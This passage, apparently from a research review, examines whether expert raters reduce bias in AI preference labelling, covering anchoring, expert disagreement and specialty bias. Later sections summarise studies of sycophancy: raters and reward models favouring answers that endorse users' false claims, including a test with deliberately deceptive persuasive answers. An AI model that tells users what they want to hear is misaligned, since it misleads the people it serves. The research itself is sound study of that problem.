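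These findings are compatible with Kahan and colleagues' because the two studies mostly concern different kinds of knowledge. Drummond and Fischhoff measured general education, and nearly everyone in a national survey is a lay person on the origin of the universe. A lawyer answering a question about climate change is in the same position as the judges in Kahan's study when they answered questions outside the law. She has a good education but no professional method for settling the question and no duty to set her politics aside.

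The tasks were different too, since people in the survey said what they believed, while people in the legal experiment applied a rule to a case. Someone with more education may know better which view of evolution her church or party holds, or be better at defending that view. Either would widen the gap even if she made no mistakes in her professional work. The survey analysis was also correlational, so it can't establish that education caused the division.

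Many prompts fall only partly within an expert's field. A pharmacist's training covers whether emergency contraception is safe to take with another medicine, but it helps her much less in judging whether a pharmacist who objects to emergency contraception should have to supply it. Her rating of an answer that discusses both might be fair on the drug interaction and partisan on the duty to supply, but a preference label would combine the two in a single choice. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a prompt a rater's training covers than whether she is an expert.

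### Noticing endorsement in supportive replies

Two studies compared how experts and lay people judge replies to someone in distress, a task much closer to preference labelling. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, wrote three replies to each of 30 Reddit posts: one without special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. Each of 94 American adults judged the three replies to a single post. Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme independently judged 60 of the 90 replies.

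Both groups checked each reply for nine behaviours, which the researchers sorted into soothing, reframing and endorsing. If a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday out of selfishness, telling her that it makes sense to feel hurt is soothing, and suggesting that the sister may have been overwhelmed is reframing. Agreeing that the sister is selfish is endorsing, as is accepting the woman's explanation of events or intensifying the emotion in her account.

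Chi and colleagues compared the majority verdict of about three lay raters with cases on which both trained annotators agreed:

| Behaviour | Lay raters noticed it when present | Lay raters agreed when it was absent | Agreement between trained annotators (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

Lay raters noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had identified. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share they noticed runs from 42 to 75 per cent, so the study does not show that endorsement is harder to notice than reframing. The annotators also agreed least about endorsement, so the instances that both identified may have been unusually clear.

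Lay raters agreed so little about endorsement that a developer would need to average ratings from about 27 of them to get a reliability of 0.7, if their errors were independent. The average would still miss endorsement that most lay people overlook.

Although the lay raters failed to notice endorsement, they didn't appear to reward it. When Chi and colleagues asked them to rate how helpful the replies were on a scale from 0 to 4, the friend's replies averaged 2.87, the therapist's 2.78 and the plain ones 2.73. The estimated difference between friend and therapist was 0.10 points (90 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.27), within the half-point margin that the researchers had chosen in advance for treating the two as equivalent.

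That comparison can't rule out a strong preference for endorsement, because the friend's replies endorsed the user's views only modestly more often than the therapist's did. Across nearly 9,000 replies in the larger study, the friend's endorsed the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often. If lay raters gave a full extra point for such an endorsement, that gap would raise the friend's average by only 0.13 points, well inside the interval. The 90 rated replies weren't a random sample of the larger set, so their gap may have been different. Comparing replies with and without endorsement, but with similar soothing and reframing, would test the preference more directly.

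The researchers asked only the lay group about helpfulness, so the study can't show whether lay people reward endorsement more than experts do. But the difference in what the two groups notice could affect preference data even if their preferences are the same. Suppose everyone takes one point off a reply when they notice endorsement. Raters who always identified endorsement correctly would penalise endorsing replies by a full point. Lay raters, at the rates in the table, would take an average of 0.60 points off endorsing replies and 0.14 off other replies, a net penalty of 0.46. Experts would then make the reward less favourable to endorsement because they recognise it more often.

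That assumes they object to it. A counsellor may think it right to agree with someone who has been treated badly, and Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes appropriate. The lay raters were also reading about other people's troubles. The woman who wrote about her sister might reward agreement much more strongly than a stranger does if she rated the replies herself, as in author-coupled labelling.

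### Generosity about empathy

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts to rate 200 conversations that crowdworkers had also rated. In each conversation, a person offered support to someone with a personal problem. The raters answered questions about 21 qualities, such as how much the reply validated emotions or gave practical advice.

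The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. Pairs of experts agreed moderately well (median weighted kappa 0.58), but the experts' median ratings agreed much less with the crowd's (median 0.33 across the 21 qualities). When rating how validated a reply would make the person feel, each pair of experts reached at least 0.59, but the experts and the crowd reached only 0.19.

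Generosity towards every reply, like general harshness, cancels out in preference data. The greater danger is that crowdworkers misread particular replies. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the person's pain as something everyone feels. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions.

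In 48 per cent of the conversations from that dataset that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. The experts never contradicted one another in that way. A crowdworker who makes this mistake could prefer a dismissive reply to a kind one, whether her ratings are generous or strict overall.

In one dataset, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of nine qualities, their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have inflated their scores out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. If the ratings were sincere, though, replacing the crowd with experts would produce rewards closer to professional theories of good support and further from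 how supported people felt.

This disagreement isn't evidence of agreement bias in either group. The raters scored replies for warmth, understanding and attention, and a reply can show all three while questioning the user's view. The results support hiring experts to recognise good communication, but they provide little evidence about whether those experts would also resist a false premise.

### When expertise protects

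The table below compares the conditions experts worked under in these studies. The entries on answers and feedback are judgements about the work, because the researchers did not vary those conditions.

| Task | Inside the trained field | Clear answer | Quick feedback in ordinary work | Experts compared with lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing a house | Yes | Partly, once it sells | Sometimes | Similar anchoring |
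| Predicting long-term stock returns | Yes | Only years later | No | Much less anchoring, but still some |
| Interpreting a statute | Yes | Often disputed, but with shared methods | Rarely | No detectable political bias, unlike the public |
| Judges' views on climate and cannabis | No | Mixed | No | Divided, like the public |
| Recognising endorsement in a reply | Yes | Often disputed | Rarely | Lay raters missed 40% of the agreed cases |

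The condition with the strongest support is that experts work inside their trained field, because the judges were impartial on legal problems but divided on other issues. This condition is not enough, since the estate agents were also working inside their field. Unlike the agents, the judges had a professional rule about which information to ignore. Agents have no such rule about the asking price, which is a normal part of their work.

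Quick feedback and clear answers probably help too, but the evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments on learning. *Expertise and bias* describes an experiment by Goodie and Fantino (1999) on base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a single case. Participants began with a strong bias and came close to the best possible judgements over 1,600 trials. Few professionals get so many chances to learn from their mistakes on one kind of problem. The judges also show that quick feedback isn't always necessary, since they may wait years to learn whether a higher court agrees with them, and for most decisions they never find out.

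Feedback corrects a belief only if it can show that the belief is wrong. A pharmacist who tells patients on the pill to use condoms while taking amoxicillin will rarely see one become pregnant. She would see almost the same result without the warning, because amoxicillin does not weaken the pill, but she never makes that comparison. Twenty years of practice could therefore leave her more confident in the old rule. Unless someone showed her evidence against it, rating chatbot answers wouldn't correct her either, because raters don't normally learn what happened to the user.

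## Annotation studies with expert raters

Agreement among expert raters can be a misleading measure of label quality. Researchers often rely on it because raters seldom find out whether a label was right. But raters who start from the same suggestion may agree because they share its mistakes. Competent, careful raters may also disagree if they were trained in different schools of thought.

### Correcting a machine's draft

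Labelling text from scratch is slow, so annotators often correct a machine's draft instead. The builders of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text labelled for grammar, tested this method in 1993. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) reports that, in their test, labelling parts of speech by hand took twice as long as correcting a draft, produced twice as much disagreement and led to about 50 per cent more errors. Many later projects adopted the method.

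In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether annotators who correct a draft stay too close to it. The five annotators were MIT students, mostly linguistics majors, who had trained for two months and then labelled similar sentences for another five months. They were skilled at the task but not professionals. For each word in 360 sentences, they recorded its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "She ate fish", for example, "fish" depends on "ate" as its object.

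For each sentence, one randomly chosen student wrote the labels from scratch and a second corrected them. A third and a fourth each corrected a draft from a different parser, a program that analyses grammar. The students did not know where the drafts came from. This produced three answer keys, and the researchers scored both parsers against each one. The table shows how often a parser got both the link and the relation right.

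| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A student's labels, corrected by another student | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's draft, corrected by a student | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's draft, corrected by a student | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser scored about six or seven points higher when the key came from its own draft. It also scored two or three points higher when the key came from the other parser's draft, because the two parsers' drafts partly overlapped.

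The scores alone don't show that the corrected drafts were worse, because a draft might remind an annotator of the right answer. The fifth student therefore ranked the competing labels without knowing their origin. These judges preferred the key that began with a student's labels in 58 to 64 per cent of disputes about links and relations. The figure rose to 78 to 81 per cent where a student had approved a choice that only one parser had made.

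Quality fell by less than the rise in the parsers' scores suggests. The key made from Turbo's draft and the students' own key, made without a parser's draft, had different links for 444 of the 6,979 words. The judges preferred the students' link in 64 per cent of those cases, a net advantage of about 124 words, or less than 2 per cent of the text. By comparison, Turbo's score for links alone rose by 4.6 points. Some of the advantage of the students' own key may be because two students worked on it, while only one worked on each of the others.

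### How a shared draft produces agreement

Two people who correct the same draft may agree because neither changed it. Berzak and colleagues report that the Penn Treebank's annotators agreed on 92.8 per cent of part-of-speech tags when they started from scratch and on 96.5 per cent when they corrected a tagger's output. Some of that increase may reflect better labels, but agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy.

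Suppose two annotators each answer 100 yes-or-no questions from scratch. Each gets 90 right, and their errors are independent. If they instead correct a shared draft that contains 20 errors, leave its 80 correct answers alone, and each independently fixes half the errors, each still gets 90 right.

| Method | Each annotator's accuracy | Agreement | Both wrong | Chance they are right when they agree |
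|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 90% | 82% | 1% | 99% |
| Correcting a shared draft | 90% | 90% | 5% | 94% |

The draft makes shared mistakes five times as common. A developer who rechecks only the labels annotators disagree on will miss all of these mistakes.

Fort and Sagot found both this effect and real improvement. Two annotators labelled parts of speech in 50 sentences by hand, and later labelled the same sentences starting from drafts. An accurate tagger produced half the drafts and a poor one produced the rest.

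| | Agreement (chance-corrected) | More accurate annotator | Less accurate annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, all 50 sentences | 0.947 | – | – |
| By hand, first 25 | – | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| Accurate draft, first 25 | 0.983 | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| By hand, last 25 | – | 98.1% | 94.6% |
| Poor draft, last 25 | 0.944 | 95.8% | 95.2% |

With the accurate draft, agreement rose, but the better annotator's accuracy fell by about one word in 512. About four of this annotator's nine remaining errors were past participles labelled as adjectives, a mistake the tagger also tended to make. But the weaker annotator made only half as many errors as before, so some of the extra agreement came from better accuracy. Both annotators had also seen the sentences before.

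The poor draft harmed only the better annotator, whose new errors were so obvious that Fort and Sagot blamed a lapse in concentration. Both annotators said they concentrated harder without a draft. A bad draft may therefore harm an expert more than a novice, but two annotators are far too few to establish that. In an earlier study that Fort and Sagot cite, however, drafts influenced untrained annotators more than trained ones.

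### Drafts from language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, a task with no agreed answer. Those who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them, which brought majority decisions closer to the model's and significantly changed how often each label appeared. The suggestions did not make the crowdworkers faster, but generally made them more confident. The model also scored higher when the researchers tested it against labels that its suggestions had influenced.

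Since the themes were a matter of interpretation, the closer match with the model doesn't show whether the labels became better or worse. The experiment also doesn't show whether domain experts would have resisted the suggestions, but Schroeder and colleagues cite a study in which analysts who saw a model's topics for a set of texts drew up different lists than analysts who hadn't seen them.

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts checked and edited a model's proposed revisions to the instructions for annotators, but this added little or nothing to the accuracy that the model's revisions achieved alone. Rationale labelling, another way of using experts, took about three hours per expert and produced the largest gain, so the instructions could have been better than the ones the checking experts approved. Anchoring may explain why those experts didn't improve them, but bad instructions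 may also be hard to spot without working through examples.

The team behind *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset, tried to avoid anchoring by hiding the model's labels until annotators had made their own.

Raters comparing two chatbot answers usually have no draft to correct, but the user's premise may bias them in a similar way, because every rater of that prompt reads it. If the claim about amoxicillin sways five pharmacists a little, they may agree on the answer that accepts it because they all read the same claim, just as two annotators agree on a parser's mistake because they both started from its output.

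### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts who judge answers without a shared draft can agree very little. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then worked independently without knowing which model had written each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two about possible harm and six about quality.

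The researchers measured inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer states the limits of an AI system) to 0.295 for active listening. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.22–0.56.

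Jafari and colleagues found disagreement among psychiatrists throughout and emphasise that it was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although their own figures put it marginally higher for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for those that risked supporting self-harm, against 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference between suicide and attention-deficit disorder was modest, at 0.14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26).

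Their average scores for boundaries differed by as much as 1.69 points, with one psychiatrist averaging 3.82 and another 2.13. For empathy, the largest gap was 1.24. Interviews after the rating suggested that each psychiatrist had a different idea of what makes a good answer:

- The most generous put safety first and asked whether an answer could hurt someone. An answer that did no harm generally passed, even if it offered little help.
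- The second asked whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe answer could fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat.
- The strictest stressed cultural context, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another.

The strictest psychiatrist gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI system and not a professional. As a result, 332 of the 360 answers received a 2. The psychiatrist who put safety first was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Training a language model on the strict scores would reward it for repeating a disclaimer that the other psychiatrist considered unnecessary.

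### From disagreement about scores to disagreement about winners

Some of this disagreement would disappear from preference data, because if one rater is consistently stricter than another, that difference cancels out when each compares two answers. The intraclass correlation that the researchers used counts this difference in strictness as disagreement.

Jafari and colleagues also report a value of −0.203 for boundaries on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of reliability. They take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can be negative just because some raters are consistently stricter than others. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, which suggests that the scores tended to rise and fall together, though weakly.

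The strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every answer the same score for boundaries, so boundaries would rarely have decided their choice between two answers. Other differences in outlook could still change which answer a psychiatrist prefers. Suppose one answer to a suicidal user gives a crisis number and stops, while another first asks what has happened and then gives the number. The psychiatrist who puts safety first might choose the shorter answer, and the one who worries about losing the user might choose the longer one. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask psychiatrists to compare answers directly.

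Because the panel had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the interviews also cannot separate outlook from personal habit. The researchers argue that the strictest rater had a coherent view because this psychiatrist considered the answers both less adequate and more harmful than the others did. But the paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on the harm scales means more harm or less. If 5 meant the safest answer, as the rubric states, this psychiatrist considered the answers less harmful than the others did.

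### Standards that experts cannot fully state

The psychiatrists explained their standards after rating, so they may partly have been justifying their scores. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether experts' stated standards help to predict their scores. Nine experts in language technology and IT rated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, and later described their backgrounds and criteria. The researchers then tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores.

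Adding an expert's criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, compared with giving it only the expert's background. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words, or invented tidy rules afterwards. The technique may also be at fault. Other researchers mostly use it to change facts stored in a model, and it may be poor at teaching a model rules.

Before any adaptation, the model matched one expert's scores 34 per cent of the time and another's only 2 per cent. If reward models behave similarly, they may learn the preferences of some experts on a panel more easily than those of others.

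Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't state how many scores were compared, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. Repeat ratings are still useful because they show how consistent each expert is. None of the psychiatrists rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement between them may have come from each one's own inconsistency.

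More training might help, but probably not enough to make experts interchangeable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which raters of counselling sessions received about 40 hours of training but reached only fair reliability on some qualities. In their own study, they averaged separate ratings from 15 counselling experts and treated the result as a professional standard for comparison, not as the truth.

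Unclear instructions are another cause of disagreement. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft guidelines for gaps before work starts, so that experts don't interpret the same instruction differently. A written rule about disclaimers would probably have brought the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries much closer together. But whoever wrote the rule would then have decided whether disclaimers are necessary, which was the question that divided the psychiatrists.

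### When the choice of specialist decides the winner

The answers a developer gets from experts can depend heavily on which specialists it hires. For *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000), a team led by Jack Fowler and Michael Barry surveyed 504 urologists, who operate on the prostate, and 559 radiation oncologists, who treat it with radiation, about prostate cancer. For men with a medium-grade tumour that had not spread who were expected to live more than ten years, 93 per cent of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72 per cent of the radiation oncologists considered surgery and radiotherapy equally good.

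Suppose these doctors had to choose between an answer recommending surgery and one recommending radiotherapy. To turn the survey into votes, assume that doctors who considered the treatments equal would split evenly, and that everyone else who did not prefer surgery would choose radiotherapy. The Bradley-Terry model then gives these reward gaps:

| Panel | Share choosing surgery | Reward advantage for surgery |
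|---|---|---|
| Urologists | 93% | +2.59 |
| Radiation oncologists | 36% | −0.58 |
| Equal numbers of each | 64.5% | +0.60 |

The winning treatment depends on who is on the panel. Even a panel with equal numbers of urologists and radiation oncologists favours surgery, because the urologists were much more one-sided, so balancing the specialities would not have made the reward neutral.

Doctors may answer a survey differently from how they advise a patient. Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, therefore analysed recorded appointments at an American hospital, where 108 men with localised prostate cancer each saw a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Urologists recommended surgery, alone or as one of several equal options, to 79 per cent of the men, and radiation oncologists to 57 per cent. Urologists recommended radiotherapy to 31 per cent,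 and radiation oncologists to 68 per cent. Both groups advised the same men, so differences between patients cannot explain the gaps.

The two specialists' recommendations matched exactly for only 33 of the men. This count treats "surgery" and "surgery or radiotherapy" as a mismatch. Only 14 men heard one specialist recommend surgery alone and the other radiotherapy alone. Many disagreements between experts may likewise be about whether one answer is better or both are acceptable, and forcing experts to choose one answer would hide that distinction.

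Most specialists in both groups surveyed also agreed in not recommending watchful waiting for the least aggressive tumours, a position that now looks doubtful. According to AHRQ (2000), the US health research agency that sponsored the survey, fewer than a quarter of each group would recommend it, even though men with such tumours seemed to live a normal lifespan without aggressive treatment. A panel drawn from either group, or equally from both, would probably have voted against an answer that recommended waiting.

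Later evidence further weakened the case for immediate treatment. Stenger (2023), in *Active Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Localized Prostate Cancer*, reports on a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After 15 years, deaths from prostate cancer did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Telling an outlook from confirmation bias

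The survey shows that specialists favoured their own treatment, but not why. When the doctors answered in 1998, trials had not settled which treatment was better. The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk of complications, so ignorance of the side effects probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Surgeons may have weighed the uncertain benefits differently, or people who believed in surgery may have been more likely to become surgeons. Surgeons may also have remembered the operations that went well and explained away those that didn't, which would be confirmation bias.

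Low reliability doesn't show why raters disagree. They may have different priorities, misread the evidence in different directions, interpret vague instructions differently or change their minds from month to month. Reliability also falls when the answers are all similarly good, because there are few real differences to detect. High reliability doesn't prove that a panel is fair either, as Mahoney warned.

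The test suggested earlier for peer reviewers could help to distinguish an expert's outlook from confirmation bias. Researchers would point out the same flaw on both sides and ask how serious it is. Suppose an answer recommending surgery and one recommending radiotherapy both fail to mention monitoring. A urologist who considers the omission equally serious in both may still prefer surgery on principle. If urologists and radiation oncologists each consistently excuse the omission in the answer that recommends their own specialty's treatment, they are probably showing confirmation bias.

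The strictest psychiatrist marked down nearly every answer that lacked a disclaimer, and so seems to have passed an informal version of this test. But an expert can apply a belief consistently even if they formed it through a biased reading of the evidence. A urologist who favours surgery because of a one-sided memory of past patients might judge every answer by the same standard and still reward answers that agree with a mistaken belief.

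The reward model receives the same label in either case, but the developer needs a different remedy for each. Better rating procedures might reduce confirmation bias, but they cannot be used to determine whether a suicidal user first needs a crisis number or a conversation, so the developer still has to choose whose outlook to reward.

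## What preference datasets and a deployed model show

Preference datasets contain the choices that train reward models, so they are the most direct place to look for agreement bias. Researchers have looked for it in several large ones. The raters were mostly crowdworkers and ordinary users, so the results show how much bias there might be for experts to remove.

### The regression behind the claim

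Much of the evidence that raters reward agreement goes back to one dataset. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on about two dozen qualities, including truthfulness, politeness and how well each answer matched the user's views. On each quality, answer A scored +1 if it had more than answer B, −1 if it had less and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

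P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is answer A's score on one quality, and each α is the weight of that quality. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward split among named qualities. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same dataset. The listed qualities therefore seem to cover most of what was predictable about these raters' choices.

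No single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, though sounding authoritative sometimes mattered more. An answer that matched the user's views better but was otherwise equal would therefore win at most about 56 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, close to the +0.26 in the earlier worked example. But raters also preferred truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

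The weight on matching the user's views is an imperfect measure of sycophancy. GPT-4 was asked which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user asking about contraception says she dislikes taking tablets, a good answer should suit that preference, and raters should reward it. The question also did not distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Because the regression adjusts for truthfulness, the weight describes a choice between two equally truthful answers, and a rater with sound judgement might well choose the one that suits the user better.

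The regression also doesn't include the raters' own beliefs, so it can't distinguish siding with the user from favouring answers that match those beliefs. It would help to know who wrote the prompts, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF's crowdworkers as choosing the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests, which leaves open whether they did. If they did, the labels would be author-coupled in form, but a request invented for a paid task may not reflect its writer's beliefs. HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence about the effect of author-coupled labelling.

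### Raters who did not write the prompt

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which the raters were definitely not the users. They listed 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, a language model wrote one answer explaining why the user was wrong and another arguing persuasively that the user was right. Five crowdworkers compared the two answers without the internet or any other way to check facts.

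The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to the claim being true. The false answers had an unusual advantage, because the researchers instructed the model to deceive and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The paper describes no such selection for the corrections. The test therefore shows how raters might respond to a very persuasive sycophantic model, not how often they accept ordinary false answers.

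Some of the hardest items are also open to dispute, including the claims that keto diets are safe and effective for weight loss and that "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the claims they treated as misconceptions may be true. A dietitian might have professional reasons to prefer the answer that defends the keto diet, so specialists would not always give the label the researchers counted as correct.

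The reward model behind Claude 2 had similar problems. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer above the full correction 45 per cent of the time. It also scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95 per cent of the time, though this is less worrying because a bare correction doesn't explain what is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need methods that go beyond unaided, non-expert ratings. This is a reason to try experts, but the study did not test any. A crowdworker might choose a false answer because she already believes the claim, because the answer persuades her, or because she sides with the user. A specialist should make the first two mistakes less often in her own field, but her knowledge would not obviously stop her from siding with the user out of kindness.

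### A second look at three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined HH-RLHF again, along with two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the public site now called Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, about 41,800 in all.

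An automated grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then scored each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Because the labels recorded whether the user was right, the researchers could separate deserved agreement from sycophancy, which was not possible with the 2023 regression.

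| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and cite an analysis of four datasets that found small differences in the same direction. But the margin counts every tie as evidence of no preference, even though raters can't show a preference for agreement when both answers are equally agreeable. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, slightly above the maximum of about 56 per cent in the earlier regression. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only the regression adjusts for other qualities.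 Still, the newer study gives no sign that the effect in HH-RLHF is smaller than Sharma and colleagues reported.

Mistakes by the grader may also have made the margins too small. The grader matched human labels on about 92 per cent of 398 examples, but this tested only a yes-or-no question, whether the answer agreed inappropriately. The seven-step scale is harder to apply, and in one part of the check the grader mostly erred by confusing neighbouring steps. If such errors are random, they shrink the margins towards zero.

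### When agreement is a mistake

Agreement bias does most harm when the user is wrong. Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 8.8 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 6.4 per cent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat this difference of about two points as slight. But in the remaining 85 per cent, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so raters had no chance to choose between the two kinds of answer.

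The next table counts only pairs whose answers received different verdicts. It also shows the opposite mistake, inappropriate pushback, which means challenging a user who is right or has good grounds for her view.

| Dataset | Raters chose the answer that agreed inappropriately | Raters chose the answer that pushed back inappropriately |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
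| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters usually rejected answers that wrongly contradicted the user. When an answer wrongly agreed with the user, they did no better than random guessing in Community Alignment and somewhat worse in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Those two datasets each supplied about 2,500 or more of the pairs behind the first column, so their figures are unlikely to be due to chance.

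These results don't prove that raters liked the mistaken agreement itself. The agreeing answer may also have been warmer, longer or better written, and the table doesn't adjust for that. The grader reported inappropriate agreement too often. In the larger part of the check against human labels, it flagged 155 answers, and most of the human judges disagreed with it on 24 of them.

The difference between the columns suggests that knowledge might help when an answer confirms a user's mistake. A user who is right about amoxicillin can easily see that an answer has wrongly contradicted her, but if she is wrong and the answer agrees with her, nothing in it alerts her to the mistake. A pharmacist should notice the mistake more often, unless she shares it.

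### The kind of claim and the rater's role

The preference for agreement varied greatly with the subject. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters there slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

This pattern fits the author-coupling conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts and may have a personal stake in a quarrel they describe. But the overall margin was larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in their prompts, language models and instructions. The 23.4-point figure may also be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, half of them ties, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about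 13 points either way.

Chatbot Arena's voters did not always prefer agreement. When users made an invalid claim but seemed to welcome correction, the margin for agreement was −3.5 points, compared with +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Users who want to learn whether they are wrong may therefore be reasonable judges of answers to their own prompts.

The grader rated users low in openness if they were defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement was 21.8 points when openness was low and 13.4 when it was high. HH-RLHF showed a similar difference. Experts who write their own prompts will often state a premise as settled because it is settled in their daily work. Their prompts may resemble those where raters favoured agreement most, though the studies did not include such experts.

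The possible harm from wrongly agreeing with the user had no consistent effect on the margin. As the possible harm went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. When the stakes were high, HH-RLHF crowdworkers may have been more careful, while Chatbot Arena voters with a real problem may have wanted more reassurance. This explanation is uncertain because the types of claim may also have changed with the stakes.

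Community Alignment's margin was still only 0.7 points among its English examples, so language does not explain why it is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its raters may have judged answers with values explicitly in mind, while Chatbot Arena's voters picked what they personally liked. If that is right, the same person could show more or less agreement bias depending on the task, regardless of expertise.

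The newer study therefore corrects the 2023 account mainly by showing that much of the rewarded agreement was deserved and that the preference for agreement varies. But its figures for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena suggest that raters can't be relied on to reject undeserved agreement.

### Agreement in trained reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for the bias in reward models' scores. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128.

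These scores were higher for agreement than for correction on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This is the positive gap mentioned earlier, which Shapira and colleagues also call a positive reward tilt. It was slightly more common when the user challenged the model's initial answer by asking whether it was sure. On most prompts, the reward models favoured the correction. The percentages count every prompt where agreement scored higher, however small the difference.

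The tilt also predicted how agreement changed when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. As the number of answers rose, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and rarer on prompts with a negative one. The researchers had calculated the tilt from a different model's answers, so it predicted behaviour beyond the data it was based on.

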